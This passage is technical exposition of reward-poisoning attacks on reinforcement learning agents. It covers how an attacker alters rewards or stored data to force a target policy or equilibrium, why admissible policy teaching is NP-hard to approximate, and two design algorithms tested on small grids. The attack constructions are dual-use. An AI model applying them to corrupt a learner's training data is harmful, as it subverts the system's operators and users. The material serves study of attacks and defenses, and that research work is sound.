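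More generally, if the features of the target's own actions at each step span all d dimensions, the attacker has no freedom left, and only a target policy that is already strictly best passes the test. This protection depends on the learner using the features, because a learner that kept a separate average for each action would be misled by the false zeros.

Features can make an attack impossible even when the attacker's budget is unlimited. In one-step episodes, if the target action's features are halfway between those of two other actions, its reward is always the average of theirs and can never exceed both. Here and in the two-state example, the restriction only adds linear equations to the attacker's problem. These shrink the set of available reward functions but keep it convex, so a solver can quickly establish that no suitable attack exists.

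An attacker who cannot force the exact target policy might accept a similar one. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend their program to a set of target policies that visit the same states. If the policies visit different states, the attacker has to solve a separate program for each, and there may be exponentially many.

### Testing the prediction

Few realistic environments are linear MDPs, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used contrastive representation learning, which trains neural networks to find features under which an environment is approximately linear. They applied it to four simulated tasks: crossing a grid of ice (FrozenLake), making a two-legged robot run (Half-Cheetah), driving a car up a hill (Mountain-Car) and balancing a pendulum. The target policies included running backwards, climbing the opposite hill and holding the pendulum out sideways.

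Training is random, so each run produced different features, and the program classed some versions of a task as attackable and others as robust. The experiment ran a white-box attack of up to 20,000 episodes on 100 attackable and 100 robust versions of each task. It measured whether the attacker's cumulative cost fell below a straight line fitted to the early part of the run, and whether the learner ended up showing the target behaviour.

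| Task | Attackable: cost fell below the line | Attackable: learner showed the target behaviour | Robust: cost did not fall below the line | Robust: learner did not show the target behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| Mountain-Car | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The prediction was usually right, and slightly more reliable for attackable versions. In 12% of the supposedly robust Mountain-Car versions, the learner did show the target behaviour, by a loose criterion that only required the car's average position to be to the left of its starting point. The results in the robust columns are also limited evidence of robustness, because the failure of one attack doesn't rule out others. Since the same task could receive either label, the label describes the learned features rather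 than the task. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues say the label may not carry over to the original environment.

There is also an attack for someone who does not know the rewards or transitions. For roughly the first √T episodes, the attacker gives the learner invented rewards that favour the target policy, and uses the data to estimate how large a penalty each other action needs. The attacker then applies these penalties and a limited correction for the earlier false rewards. The total attack cost grows like T to the power 3/4, up to logarithmic factors, if the learner is of a particular optimistic type and the data meet several conditions. If this procedure fails to find an attack, the environment may still be attackable by other means.

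### Making a joint policy dominant

With several learners, the best action for one can depend on what the others do. A Markov game extends the MDP to this case. In each state all players act at once, and their joint action determines the next state and each player's reward. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. A game may have several equilibria, so an attacker who makes the target joint policy an equilibrium cannot be sure that the learners will settle on it.

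Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this difficulty by making the target a dominant-strategy equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each player's target action is best whatever the others do at that moment. For every player i, state s, alternative action a_i and combination a₋ᵢ of the other players' actions, the attacker requires

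Q_i(s, (π†_i(s), a₋ᵢ)) ≥ Q_i(s, (a_i, a₋ᵢ)) + ε

at every step, where the action values assume that everyone follows the target policy from the next step on. An equilibrium of this kind is unique. The attacker needs to assume only that learners avoid dominated actions, meaning actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the others do.

Dominance gives linear constraints because each constraint compares two action values with the other players' actions fixed, so the attacker doesn't have to work out how the players will respond to one another. Future values are linear in the rewards, as they are for a single learner.

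The prisoner's dilemma makes a good example. Each of two players can cooperate or defect, and the first number in each cell is the row player's reward:

| Original game | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting is dominant here. Suppose the attacker, or a well-meaning designer, wants both players to cooperate, with a margin of 0.1. For the row player, cooperating must pay 0.1 more than defecting when the other player cooperates, and 0.1 more when the other player defects. At present it pays 2 less and 1 less, so the two constraints need changes of 2.1 and 1.1. They involve different rewards, so neither change helps with the other. The column player needs the same changes, and the total cost under L1 is 6.4, assuming one data record per joint action. One of the cheapest solutions is:

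| Altered game | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1.1, 2.9 |
| **Defect** | 2.9, 1.1 | 1, 1 |

The attacker could make mutual cooperation a Nash equilibrium by lowering the two rewards of 5 to 2.9, a total change of 4.2, but mutual defection would also remain an equilibrium. A total change of 5.3 would remove that second equilibrium by making cooperation dominant for the row player alone. The column player would then have to work out that the row player will cooperate. The last 1.1 makes cooperation dominant for the column player too, so the attack doesn't rely on that reasoning.

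Attacking each learner separately with a single-learner method can require larger changes to the data than attacking them together. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a player earns 3 or 1 from the target action, depending on what the other player does, and 2 or 0 respectively from the alternative. The target action is already dominant, so no attack is needed. But if the player mostly earned 1 from the target action and 2 from the alternative in the data, a learner that ignored the other player's actions would prefer the alternative, and the attacker would have to change the data to reverse that preference.

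Learners may also allow for sampling error by considering a range of plausible games. The attacker must then make the target action's lowest plausible value exceed the highest plausible value of every other action. Wu and colleagues show that the attacker's problem is still a linear program under the L1 cost. If rewards lie between −b and b, a solution exists whenever ε is at most 2b − (H + 1)ρ, where ρ is the largest margin of error in the estimated rewards. The data must contain every joint action in every state at every step, because otherwise the attacker cannot be certain of steering some learners.

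With n players and A actions each, that requirement imposes n(A − 1)Aⁿ⁻¹ inequalities at every state and step, which is 4 in the prisoner's dilemma but about 78 million for 10 players with 5 actions each. The program is still polynomial in the size of its input, since the table of rewards is itself exponential in n. The minimum attack cost can also grow exponentially, and Wu and colleagues construct data sets for which it is at least proportional to n·Aⁿ⁻¹. *Inception* (2024), a paper on misinformation in Markov games, also keeps the computation manageable by considering only fake rewards that give dominant strategies.

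### Installing a unique equilibrium

Two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, need fewer constraints. If, in every state, each player would strictly lose by deviating alone from a deterministic joint policy, that policy is the only equilibrium. The attacker can therefore ignore what would happen if both players deviated at once. With five actions each, this takes 8 inequalities per state and step instead of 40. *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (2023) uses this result to build a linear program for poisoning stored data.

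In *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value*, Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023) allow the target to be mixed, where the players choose at random with given probabilities. The designer changes the rewards and may also require the game's value (the first player's expected total reward) to lie in a given range. Most of the conditions for a unique equilibrium are again linear. Every action a player uses must give the same value against the opponent's target policy, and every unused action must be strictly worse.

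A further condition ensures that the players cannot shift probability among the actions they use without breaking the equilibrium. It requires a matrix built from the rewards for those actions to be invertible, which is not a convex condition. In matching pennies, for example, each player shows heads or tails, and the first player wins 1 if they match and loses 1 if they differ. The unique equilibrium is for both players to choose each side half the time, and this remains true if all the payoffs change sign. But in the average of the two games every payoff is zero, so any behaviour is an equilibrium.

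The problem is still easy to solve to any accuracy. Wu and colleagues drop the invertibility condition, solve the remaining convex program with small margins, and then add a small random multiple of a generalised rock-paper-scissors game. They construct that game so that its unique equilibrium is the target and its value is zero. The sum still satisfies the linear conditions and is invertible with probability 1. As the margins shrink, the objective approaches its lowest possible value. On a laptop, they solved one-step games with 512 actions per player in about 10 seconds.

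A suitable game exists exactly when both players use the same number of actions as each other in every state and step, and the required range contains a value strictly between −Hb and Hb. The numbers must match because otherwise the equilibrium would not be unique. For example, if one player always takes the same action while the other mixes two, the second player must be indifferent between the two and could change the mixture slightly without giving the first a reason to deviate.

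One test made a simplified version of the finger game Morra fair. The row player's original rewards were 2 and −3 in the first row and −3 and 4 in the second, which gave the game a value of −1/12. Changing the rewards to 2.04 and −2.86 in the first row and −2.86 and 4 in the second raised the value to zero without altering how the players should mix their actions.

For a deterministic target, a designer who pays only for the changed rewards that players actually collect can often avoid any lasting cost by altering only the rewards for deviations. A mixed target also requires the players to know the altered rewards exactly. If they estimate the rewards from noisy data, the games that plausibly fit the data generally have different mixed equilibria, and the designer cannot choose rewards that give all these games the same one.

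## Ruling out actions instead of forcing one policy

A designer often knows what a learner must not do without caring about everything else it does. A gardener who wants a robot to keep off the grass may not mind which path it takes instead. Banihashem and colleagues call the task of finding rewards for this purpose admissible policy teaching. The designer lists the permitted actions in each state. An admissible policy takes only permitted actions in the states it visits, and what it would do in other states doesn't matter. In its simplest form, the problem is

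minimise ‖R − R̄‖₂
subject to: every policy in OPT(R) is admissible,

where ‖·‖₂ is the Euclidean distance and OPT(R) is again the set of near-optimal policies. The general problem also subtracts λ times the learner's score under the true reward from the cost, so that the learner remains useful. Setting λ = 0 drops that term, and the problem is already hard without it.

A designer who needs only a feasible solution, rather than an optimal one, can penalise every forbidden action so heavily that no near-optimal policy takes one. Banihashem and colleagues use a different construction to show that a solution exists whenever there is an admissible policy. They pick one such policy, assign a reward of t to its actions in the states it visits, and set all other rewards to 0. The chosen policy scores t, while a policy that takes forbidden actions a fraction q of the time scores at most (1 − q)t,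 so the designer can make the gap as large as needed by raising t.

Finding a low-cost solution is the hard part. The cost may represent what a designer has to pay for incentives, or an attacker's risk of detection.

### Why the suitable rewards do not form a convex set

A reward function is suitable if some admissible policy outscores every inadmissible policy by at least ε. For a given admissible policy, this condition is a set of linear inequalities in the rewards, one for each inadmissible policy, so the reward functions that satisfy it form a convex set. Because any admissible policy can meet the condition, the set of all suitable reward functions is the union of these convex sets, which is usually not convex. If every admissible policy had to outscore every inadmissible one, as in a type of task studied in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), all the inequalities would have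 to hold at once and the set would be convex.

In the earlier one-state example, actions a and b are permitted, c is forbidden and ε is 0.1. Rewards of (1.1, 0, 1) and (0, 1.1, 1), in the order a, b, c, are both suitable, but their midpoint is not, so the set of suitable rewards is not convex. This can trap an algorithm that improves its solution in small steps. Suppose the true rewards are (0.2, 0, 1). The smallest change that makes a beat c by ε raises a and lowers c by 0.45 each, a Euclidean distance of 0.636. The smallest change that makes b beat c by ε raises b and lowers c by 0.55 each, a distance of 0.778. From the second solution, every small step either breaks the constraint or increases the distance from the true rewards, so the algorithm would stop there without finding the first.

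A large number of combinations does not by itself make the problem hard. With 20 states and two permitted actions in each, there are about a million combinations. If actions have no effect on transitions, though, the designer can solve for each state separately and compare only 40 small solutions. Banihashem and colleagues note that their hardness result does not apply to such MDPs.

The problem becomes hard only when the states interact. Suppose that in each of two states, the permitted actions will be attractive enough only if one of them leads to a bonus of 1. From the first state the learner can go to room X or room Z, and from the second to room Y or room Z. Either room would do for each state considered alone, but the designer should put a single bonus in Z, because that changes the rewards by 1, whereas bonuses in X and Y would change them by √2. With hundreds of states and overlapping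 sets of rooms, the designer has to find a small collection of rooms that includes at least one reachable from each state. Many covering problems of this kind are NP-hard.

### Encoding exact cover as a choice of rewards

Suppose an instance of exact cover by 3-sets has 3k elements and l subsets. Any k subsets that cover all the elements form an exact cover, because k subsets of three elements can cover 3k elements only if none overlap.

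Banihashem and colleagues turn such a list into an MDP in which the learner makes a single real choice. From the starting state, it moves at random to one of several choice states. It picks an action there, passes through one more state and then reaches a final state, where it stays.

Each element has one choice state. Its permitted actions correspond to the subsets that contain the element, and each leads to a state representing that subset, shared by all the subset's elements. Its forbidden action leads to a dead end. In each subset state, the learner has only one action, with a true reward of 0. The altered rewards in the subset states are ω₁, …, ω_l. Raising ω_j makes the permitted action for subset j more attractive in the choice states of all three elements in that subset.

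In one extra choice state, the roles are reversed, so the permitted action leads to a dead end and the forbidden action leads to a subset state picked at random. Raising any subset reward therefore makes this forbidden action more attractive.

The true rewards for the actions in the choice states are set so that the permitted actions in the element states fall just short of the required margin. As long as the designer changes only the rewards in the subset states, the constraint reduces to two conditions:

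each element belongs to some subset j with ω_j ≥ 1 − 1/(8l)
ω₁ + … + ω_l ≤ k + 1/8

The first condition requires high rewards in enough subset states to cover every element. The second, which comes from the extra state, allows at most k high rewards if no other reward is negative. Together they require an exact cover. The small fractions provide slack that is needed later in the proof.

Without the extra state, the designer could easily find a good approximation by repeatedly picking the subset that covers the most uncovered elements. For subsets of three, this greedy method never uses more than 11/6 times the minimum number of subsets, so the Euclidean cost would be at most about 1.35 times the minimum. With the extra state, however, a cover with even one subset too many breaks the constraint.

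### An example with three subsets

As an example, suppose the elements are 1 to 6 and the subsets are {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {1,4,5}, so k = 2 and l = 3, with γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1. The learner reaches each of the seven choice states with probability 1/7, one step after the start. A difference of D between two action values in one of these states therefore changes the score by (1 − γ)·γ·D/7 = D/28, so a score margin of 0.1 requires D = 2.8.

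Banihashem and colleagues' formulas give a reward of 2.321 for each permitted action in the element states and 3.154 for the permitted action in the extra state. Forbidden actions have a reward of 0. The rewards in the subset states arrive one step later, so the learner discounts them by half. The two conditions are:

element states: 2.321 + 0.5·ω_j ≥ 2.8, so ω_j ≥ 0.958
extra state: 3.154 − 0.5·(ω₁ + ω₂ + ω₃)/3 ≥ 2.8, so ω₁ + ω₂ + ω₃ ≤ 2.125

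Under the true rewards, taking the permitted actions in the element states already gives the learner a higher score, but only by 0.083. The designer has to widen this margin to 0.1.

| Reward for {1,2,3} | Reward for {4,5,6} | Reward for {1,4,5} | Outcome | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | All six element states fall short | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Every constraint holds | 1.414 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Element 6 falls short | 1.414 |
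| 0 | 1 | 1 | Elements 2 and 3 fall short | 1.414 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | The extra state falls short | 1.732 |

Raising the first two rewards works because {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} together cover each element once. The cost is √2, or slightly less if the designer raises each reward only to 0.958. Raising all three rewards satisfies every element state but reduces the margin in the extra state to 0.095.

If {2,4,6} replaces {4,5,6}, every pair of subsets overlaps, so there is no exact cover. Elements 3, 5 and 6 each belong to only one subset, and each to a different one. All three rewards therefore have to reach 0.958, so their sum is at least 2.875, which exceeds the limit of 2.125.

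### Why the proof needs copies

So far, the designer can easily restore the margin. In the second example, raising the reward for the permitted action in the extra state by 0.125 is enough. With such a small change, the cost of a "no" instance would hardly differ from that of a "yes" instance.

To prevent this, the construction includes N copies of every choice state and dead end, but only one of each subset state. All the copies of an element state lead to the same subset states, so raising one subset reward helps every copy at once. A direct change to the extra state has to be made N times. With 10,000 copies, raising the reward by 0.125 in each gives a cost of 0.125 · √10,000 = 12.5. Spreading the change over several rewards lowers the cost somewhat, but every copy still needs some minimum change, so the cost grows like √N. The solution in the first example has a cost of √2 for any N.

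The copies also make it inefficient to penalise the forbidden action in every element state. In the first example, the designer could leave the subset rewards alone and lower the reward for that action by 0.479 in each element state. With 10,000 copies of six element states, this changes the rewards by about 117 in Euclidean norm, which is 83 times as much as raising two subset rewards.

If an exact cover exists, the minimum cost is at most √k. If none exists, adding copies can make the minimum cost exceed √k by any factor polynomial in the size of the problem.

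The published proof of this last step has a gap. Banihashem and colleagues argue that if the subset rewards add up to less than k + 1/2, then at most k of them can be high. This is true only if none of the other subset rewards is negative. Suppose we add a fourth subset, {1,2,4}, to the second example. There is still no exact cover, but the designer can raise the first three subset rewards to 1 and lower the fourth to −1. Every element then has a subset with a high reward, and the sum is 2, which is within the limit. The cost is only 2, however many copies there are.

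One more type of choice state closes the gap. Each subset also gets N copies of a state whose permitted action leads to the subset state and has the required margin only while ω_j is at least −1/(8l). If k + 1 subset rewards are high, the sum is now at least k + 7/8, which exceeds the limit of k + 1/8, so the designer again has to change something in every copy. Solutions based on an exact cover use only rewards of 0 and 1, so they are unaffected. The MDP also remains polynomial in size, so the theorem still holds.

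### The inapproximability theorem

Banihashem and colleagues' theorem concerns the problem with λ = 0. For any constant p between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to distinguish instances whose optimal cost is at most some value ξ from instances whose optimal cost is greater than

ξ · √((|S|·|A|)^(1−p)).

This remains true if ε is fixed at any positive value and γ at any value strictly between 0 and 1.

As p approaches 0, the factor approaches the square root of the number of state-action pairs. For an MDP with 10,000 pairs, the formula gives 10 at p = 0.5 and 63 at p = 0.1. But a smaller p requires more copies. Their number is polynomial in k and l for each fixed p, with a degree that grows roughly like 1/p, which is why p has to be a constant. Even for the first example above, with p = 0.5, the published formula gives about 34 billion copies for a factor of just over 1,000. That is more copies than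 necessary, but the theorem clearly describes how difficulty grows with size and doesn't show how hard any particular small MDP is.

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a solution whose cost is within this factor of the minimum, or always estimate the minimum cost to within this factor. A designer whose algorithm returns a high-cost solution may therefore have no practical way to tell whether one with a much lower cost exists. The general problem is at least as hard, because it includes λ = 0 as a special case.

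The problem remains NP-hard when ε and γ are fixed, so the difficulty does not depend on tiny margins or long planning horizons. In the MDPs used in the proof, the learner reaches the final state after three steps. Checking a proposed solution is also easy in these MDPs, because it only requires comparing the permitted and forbidden actions in each choice state.

Banihashem and colleagues prove the same hardness for a designer who picks one admissible policy and forces the learner to follow it in every state that it visits. The difficulty lies in choosing the policy, because once the policy is chosen, a convex program can find the smallest change to the rewards that forces it.

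In the proof, the designer raises the rewards for the subsets in an exact cover. Because the cover contains each element only once, each element state then has exactly one best action. Multiplying the rewards by a suitable constant makes every other choice at least ε worse for the learner, so the altered rewards force a single policy.

The same result applies to an attacker who would accept any of several harmful policies. Accepting more policies never raises the minimum attack cost, but it can make a minimum-cost attack much harder to find. The attacker can always force one of the policies instead, but the cost may be far above the minimum.

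The theorem limits the ratio of a solution's cost to the minimum cost, but not the difference. The rewards in the hard instances are very large because the learner rarely reaches any particular copy, so a fixed margin in score requires a huge difference in action values there. With 10,000 copies in the first and second examples, the rewards for permitted actions in the choice states are around 28,000, while the two minimum costs that an algorithm must distinguish are both below 10. An algorithm whose error is small relative to the rewards would therefore not contradict the theorem.

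### Other measures of cost

The theorem uses Euclidean distance to measure how much the rewards change. The same construction also works for L1, the sum of the absolute changes, and produces a larger gap, because repeating a change in N copies multiplies the L1 distance by N instead of √N. It fails for L∞, the largest single change, because changing a reward in every copy then gives the same distance as changing it in one. The theorem therefore leaves open whether the problem is hard under L∞.

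A similar question arises in inverse optimisation, where the task is to change the numbers in an optimisation problem as little as possible so that a desired solution becomes optimal. In a partial inverse problem, only part of the solution is specified. Yang (2001), in *Complexity of partial inverse assignment problem and partial inverse cut problem*, proved two such problems NP-hard when the change to each number is limited.

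For spanning trees, whether the problem is hard depends on how cost is measured. A spanning tree is a set of links that connects every point of a network without forming a loop. Suppose each link has a weight and someone will choose the tree with the greatest total weight. A designer wants to change the weights as little as possible so that some best tree uses only permitted links. As in admissible policy teaching, the designer can accept any of many solutions, and the suitable weights form a union of convex sets. Bérczi, Mendoza-Cadena and Soto (2025), in *Subset-Constrained Inverse Matroid Optimization*, give a polynomial-time algorithm for when cost is the largest change to any weight (L∞), but prove the problem NP-hard when cost is the sum of the changes (L1). Under L∞, there is always an optimal solution that raises the weight of every permitted link and lowers the weight of every other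 link by the same amount, so the designer doesn't have to decide in advance which tree should be chosen.

This shortcut does not carry over directly to MDPs. A forbidden action may lead to states where every action is permitted, as it does in the extra state of the reduction. Raising the rewards for all permitted actions would then make the forbidden action more attractive too. Also, Bérczi and colleagues accept a tie between permitted and forbidden trees, but admissible policy teaching requires a margin.

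Linear programming is a closer comparison, because the occupancy measures of an MDP are the feasible solutions of a linear program whose objective is given by the rewards. If the learner may never take a forbidden action in a given state, forbidding it fixes one variable of this program at zero and leaves the variables for permitted actions free. Buchheim and Duer (2025), in *On the feasibility of generalized inverse linear programs*, study linear programs where, as here, only some variables of the desired solution are fixed. They show that deciding whether any allowed change of the parameters can make a solution with those fixed values optimal is NP-complete, meaning NP-hard and in NP, even if only one variable is fixed.

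Buchheim and Duer's result does not directly imply that reward design is hard, because their problem also allows changes to the constants in the constraints, which in an MDP would mean changing the starting distribution, and it restricts the parameters to a given set. When rewards are unrestricted, a solution exists whenever there is an admissible policy, and the only question is how good that solution can be. Buchheim and Duer also find that some versions of their problem become tractable when the number of free variables is fixed. Reward design is also tractable when only a fixed number of states offer more than one permitted action, since the designer can efficiently try every combination of those actions.

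## Algorithms and easy cases for ruling out actions

The hard instances of admissible policy teaching all rely on one reward affecting the learner's choices in many states. This cannot happen if actions have no effect on transitions, and a short formula then gives the smallest reward change that forces an admissible policy. For other MDPs, a designer can still compute a workable solution and bounds on the best one.

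### When actions do not affect transitions

A website that picks an advert for each visitor usually doesn't affect who visits next. In an MDP of this kind, P(s, a, s′) is the same for every action a, so every policy spends the same share of time μ(s) in each state s. Switching actions in state s changes the score by μ(s) times the difference between the two rewards. A policy therefore beats every other policy by ε only if its action in each visited state has a reward at least ε/μ(s) higher than any other action there.

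Banihashem and colleagues prove that forcing an admissible policy takes the smallest change to the rewards when the policy picks the permitted action with the highest true reward in every state. Suppose some altered rewards force a permitted action with a lower true reward. Swapping the altered rewards of these two actions forces the better one instead. The swap never increases the Euclidean distance between the altered and true rewards, because it matches the larger altered reward with the larger true reward. The designer can therefore choose the action in each state by its true reward alone. This policy also has the highest true score of any admissible policy, so the designer doesn't have to give up performance to keep the change small.

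Let a* be the best permitted action in state s. The cheapest change depends on a threshold x that solves

Σ max(R̄(s, a) − x, 0) = x + ε/μ(s) − R̄(s, a*),

where the sum runs over all actions other than a*. The designer lowers any of these actions' rewards that are above x to x, leaves the rest alone, and sets the reward for a* to x + ε/μ(s). The left side is the total reduction and the right side is the increase for a*. They are equal because every constraint compares a* with one other action, so the shortest change takes reward from other actions and gives the same amount to a*. As x grows, the left side never rises and the right side always does, so there is exactly one solution.

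Take the earlier one-state example, with true rewards of 1 for the forbidden action and 0.2 and 0 for the permitted ones, and ε = 0.1. The learner is always in this state, so μ(s) = 1 and the equation becomes

1 − x = x + 0.1 − 0.2,

which gives x = 0.55. The new rewards are 0.55, 0.65 and 0, the same solution as before, at a distance of 0.636. If this were one of many states and the learner spent only 1% of its time there, the required gap would be 10 instead of 0.1. The new rewards would be −2.93, 7.07 and −2.93, a distance of 8.44.

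In the second case, the designer also lowers the reward for a permitted action, which admissible policy teaching doesn't require. If λ = 0, summing over only the forbidden actions gives the best solution to the original problem, with rewards of −4.4, 5.6 and 0, and the distance falls to 7.64.

The original problem is less simple when λ is positive. Banihashem and colleagues state that it can be solved efficiently in these MDPs, but their formula covers only the version that forces a single policy. The original objective uses the near-optimal policy with the lowest true score, and a near-optimal learner can make small mistakes in several states as long as they lower its score under the altered rewards by less than ε in total. Finding the most harmful combination is a knapsack problem, in which each mistake's weight is the score it loses under the altered rewards and its value is the true score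 it loses. Even evaluating a proposed reward function exactly is therefore NP-hard in general.

### Choosing one policy and forcing it

For general MDPs, Banihashem and colleagues replace the original problem with a surrogate that chooses an admissible policy π together with the rewards:

minimise ‖R − R̄‖₂ − λ·ρ(π, R̄)
subject to: every policy in OPT(R) agrees with π in the states that π visits.

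Every solution of the surrogate satisfies the original constraint, because a learner that agrees with π in those states never reaches any others. But the designer may have to change rewards to create an unnecessary preference between permitted actions. Suppose two permitted actions both have a reward of 1 and a forbidden one has a reward of 0. With ε = 0.1, the original problem requires no change. The surrogate requires the designer to separate the two permitted actions, for instance by changing their rewards to 1.05 and 0.95, a change with Euclidean norm 0.071.

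The surrogate's best solution has an objective value at most

(ε/μ_min)·√(|S|·|A|)

above the original optimum, where μ_min is the smallest positive share of time that any deterministic policy spends in any state. To see why, start with the best rewards for the original problem and a policy that is optimal under them. In every state this policy visits, lower the rewards for all other actions by ε/μ_min. Any policy that behaves differently must take one of these actions in some state it visits, and that costs it at least ε. The change involves at most |S|·|A| rewards, which gives the square root.

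This bound is 0.173 in the example with two good actions, but it can be far larger when some policy rarely visits some state. For example, with 100 states, 4 actions, ε = 0.1 and μ_min = 0.001, the bound is 2,000.

As explained in the previous section, the surrogate is as hard to approximate as the original problem. The additive bound doesn't contradict this, because in the hard instances it is much larger than the costs an algorithm would have to tell apart. The surrogate is still useful because it turns a search over reward functions into a search over a finite set of policies. Banihashem and colleagues' algorithms use a convex program to compute the cost of forcing each policy, and this program may overestimate the cost slightly.

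### Bounds on the best solution

A designer may want to know how large a penalty admissibility will impose before searching for a solution. Banihashem and colleagues measure this penalty by Φ, the surrogate's smallest possible sum of the reward change and λ times the loss of true score relative to an unrestricted optimal policy π*. They bound Φ using two gaps.

The performance gap Δρ is the difference in true score between π* and the best admissible policy. It gives

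(λ + (1 − γ)/2)·Δρ ≤ Φ ≤ (λ + 1/μ_min)·Δρ + (ε/μ_min)·√(|S|·|A|).

The Q-value gap ΔQ is based on individual actions. An action's loss is the amount by which its optimal action value under the true rewards falls short of the best one in the same state. For each admissible policy, take the largest loss among the actions it uses in the states it visits. ΔQ is the smallest such maximum over all admissible policies, and it gives

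(λ·μ_min + (1 − γ)/2)·ΔQ ≤ Φ ≤ (λ + √|S|)·ΔQ + (ε/μ_min)·√(|S|·|A|).

The factor (1 − γ)/2 comes from how far a reward change can move the action values. If no single reward changes by more than c, no optimal action value changes by more than c/(1 − γ). To make an action with loss ΔQ optimal, the designer has to close a gap of ΔQ between two action values, and both can move, so c must be at least (1 − γ)·ΔQ/2. For the upper bound, the designer raises the reward for each action of the chosen policy by that action's loss, which makes them all optimal. This changes at most |S| rewards by at most ΔQ each, and the last term accounts for the margin.

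Which pair of bounds is tighter depends mainly on λ. Suppose there are 24 states, γ = 0.9, μ_min = 0.01 and the margin term is negligible. At λ = 0, the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound is 2,000 for the performance gap and 98 for the Q-value gap. At λ = 1,000, the ratios are 1.1 and 100. The performance gap therefore gives tighter bounds when the designer cares mostly about the learner's true score, and the Q-value gap does when the cost of changing the rewards dominates.

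Both lower bounds can also be weak when γ is close to 1. In the one-state example, the cost of 0.636 doesn't depend on γ, and both gaps equal 0.8. But at λ = 0, both lower bounds fall from 0.2 at γ = 0.5 to 0.04 at γ = 0.9. The upper bound is 0.97 at both values of γ.

A designer can combine the two lower bounds. The loss of true score is at least Δρ, and the reward change is at least (1 − γ)·ΔQ/2, so Φ is at least λ·Δρ + (1 − γ)·ΔQ/2. The combined bound is never worse than either bound alone, because ΔQ ≥ Δρ ≥ μ_min·ΔQ.

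Banihashem and colleagues describe the performance bounds as efficient to compute, which is true of Δρ, but finding μ_min exactly can be NP-hard. If transitions are deterministic, a learner spends the least time in states that it reaches late and never revisits, so computing μ_min can involve finding the longest path that repeats no state. A smaller positive number can replace μ_min in the bounds, but this makes them looser.

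### QGreedy

QGreedy, an algorithm by Banihashem and colleagues, computes ΔQ exactly and finds a policy that attains it. The difficulty is that a bad state matters only if the learner visits it, so the algorithm has to decide which states to avoid. It works as follows:

1. Compute the optimal action values under the true rewards, and from them the loss of every permitted action.
2. In each remaining state, pick the remaining action with the smallest loss.
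3. Find the state where this smallest loss is largest. Record the loss and the current policy.
4. Delete that state and every action that might lead to it. If this leaves another state with no actions, delete that state too, along with the actions that might lead there, and so on.
5. Repeat from step 2 until a possible starting state has been deleted. Return the smallest recorded loss and its policy.

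For example, suppose a learner can cross a bridge or follow a path to a goal, and both actions are permitted. Crossing the bridge has a loss of 0 because the action values assume that the learner will behave optimally afterwards, even if that means taking a forbidden action. But the only permitted action on the other side has a loss of 5. The path has a loss of 2, with no further loss after that. In the first round, QGreedy records a loss of 5 and deletes the far side of the bridge and the action of crossing. In the second round, the largest remaining loss is 2, at the start. Deleting the starting state ends the search, and QGreedy returns the path.

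The method is exact because it never deletes a state or action that a better policy uses. If a policy's largest loss were smaller than every recorded loss, the policy could not visit the state found in step 3 of any round, or use an action that might lead there, so the method would never delete any of its states or actions. But the method eventually deletes the starting state, so no such policy exists. Each round removes at least one state, so the running time is polynomial.

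This guarantee covers only the largest loss. QGreedy does not account for how many actions have losses of that size or how often the learner takes them, so forcing its policy can require large changes to the rewards, or the policy can have a low true score. Forcing the policy still satisfies the upper bound based on ΔQ.

### Constrain-and-Optimize

The other algorithm, Constrain-and-Optimize, is a local search over policies that takes the full objective into account. It starts with the admissible policy that has the highest true score and computes the cost of forcing it. It then goes through the states that policy visits, starting with those where its action has the largest loss, since these are likely to cost the most to force.

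In each state, the algorithm temporarily bans the current action, finds the remaining policy with the highest true score, and computes the cost of forcing it. If the new policy has a lower objective value, the algorithm adopts it, makes the ban permanent and starts again from the new policy. Otherwise, it lifts the ban and moves to the next state. It stops when no single ban lowers the objective value.

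The search always ends because every improvement permanently removes an action, so there can be at most |S|·|A| improvements. The search evaluates at most |S| policies before each one. The result is never worse than forcing the best admissible policy, so it satisfies the upper bound based on Δρ. If the designer also evaluates QGreedy's policy and keeps the better of the two, the result satisfies both upper bounds.

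Neither algorithm guarantees a solution close to the optimum. In the earlier example with rooms X, Y and Z, the optimal solution is a single bonus in Z. Suppose the search starts with a policy that uses X and Y because their true rewards are slightly higher. Banning X changes only the first state's choice, and banning Y changes only the second's, so two rooms still need bonuses after either change. The search therefore stops without finding the optimal solution.

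### Tests on three small grids

Banihashem and colleagues tested the methods on three navigation tasks with γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and ε = 0.1. In each, reaching a goal sends the learner back to the start.

- **Cliff.** The goal pays 20 and every other action pays −1. The designer forbids actions that lead to cells at the edge of a cliff.
- **Action hacking.** Three goals pay 50, 10 and 5, and other actions pay −1. The designer forbids the action that leads to the goal worth 50, because someone might tamper with it after deployment and send the learner to a bad state.
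- **Grass and mud.** Two goals pay 50, four grass cells pay 10, a mud cell pays −2, and all other cells pay −1. The designer forbids stepping on the grass. There are 24 states.

The table gives the surrogate's objective value, which is the cost of the reward change minus the true score, so lower is better. The last column is only for reference, because the optimal policy takes forbidden actions in all three tasks. Forcing the optimal policy still has a cost because the designer has to create the margin.

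| Task | Best admissible policy | QGreedy | Constrain-and-Optimize | Optimal policy (not admissible) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 | 0.27 |
| Action hacking | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 | −2.04 |
| Grass and mud | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 | −9.54 |

On the cliff, the local search kept its initial policy, which takes a longer, safe route to the goal. QGreedy's policy moved back and forth between the start and the cell below it. The largest loss in this loop is no greater than on the safe route, but the learner never reaches the goal.

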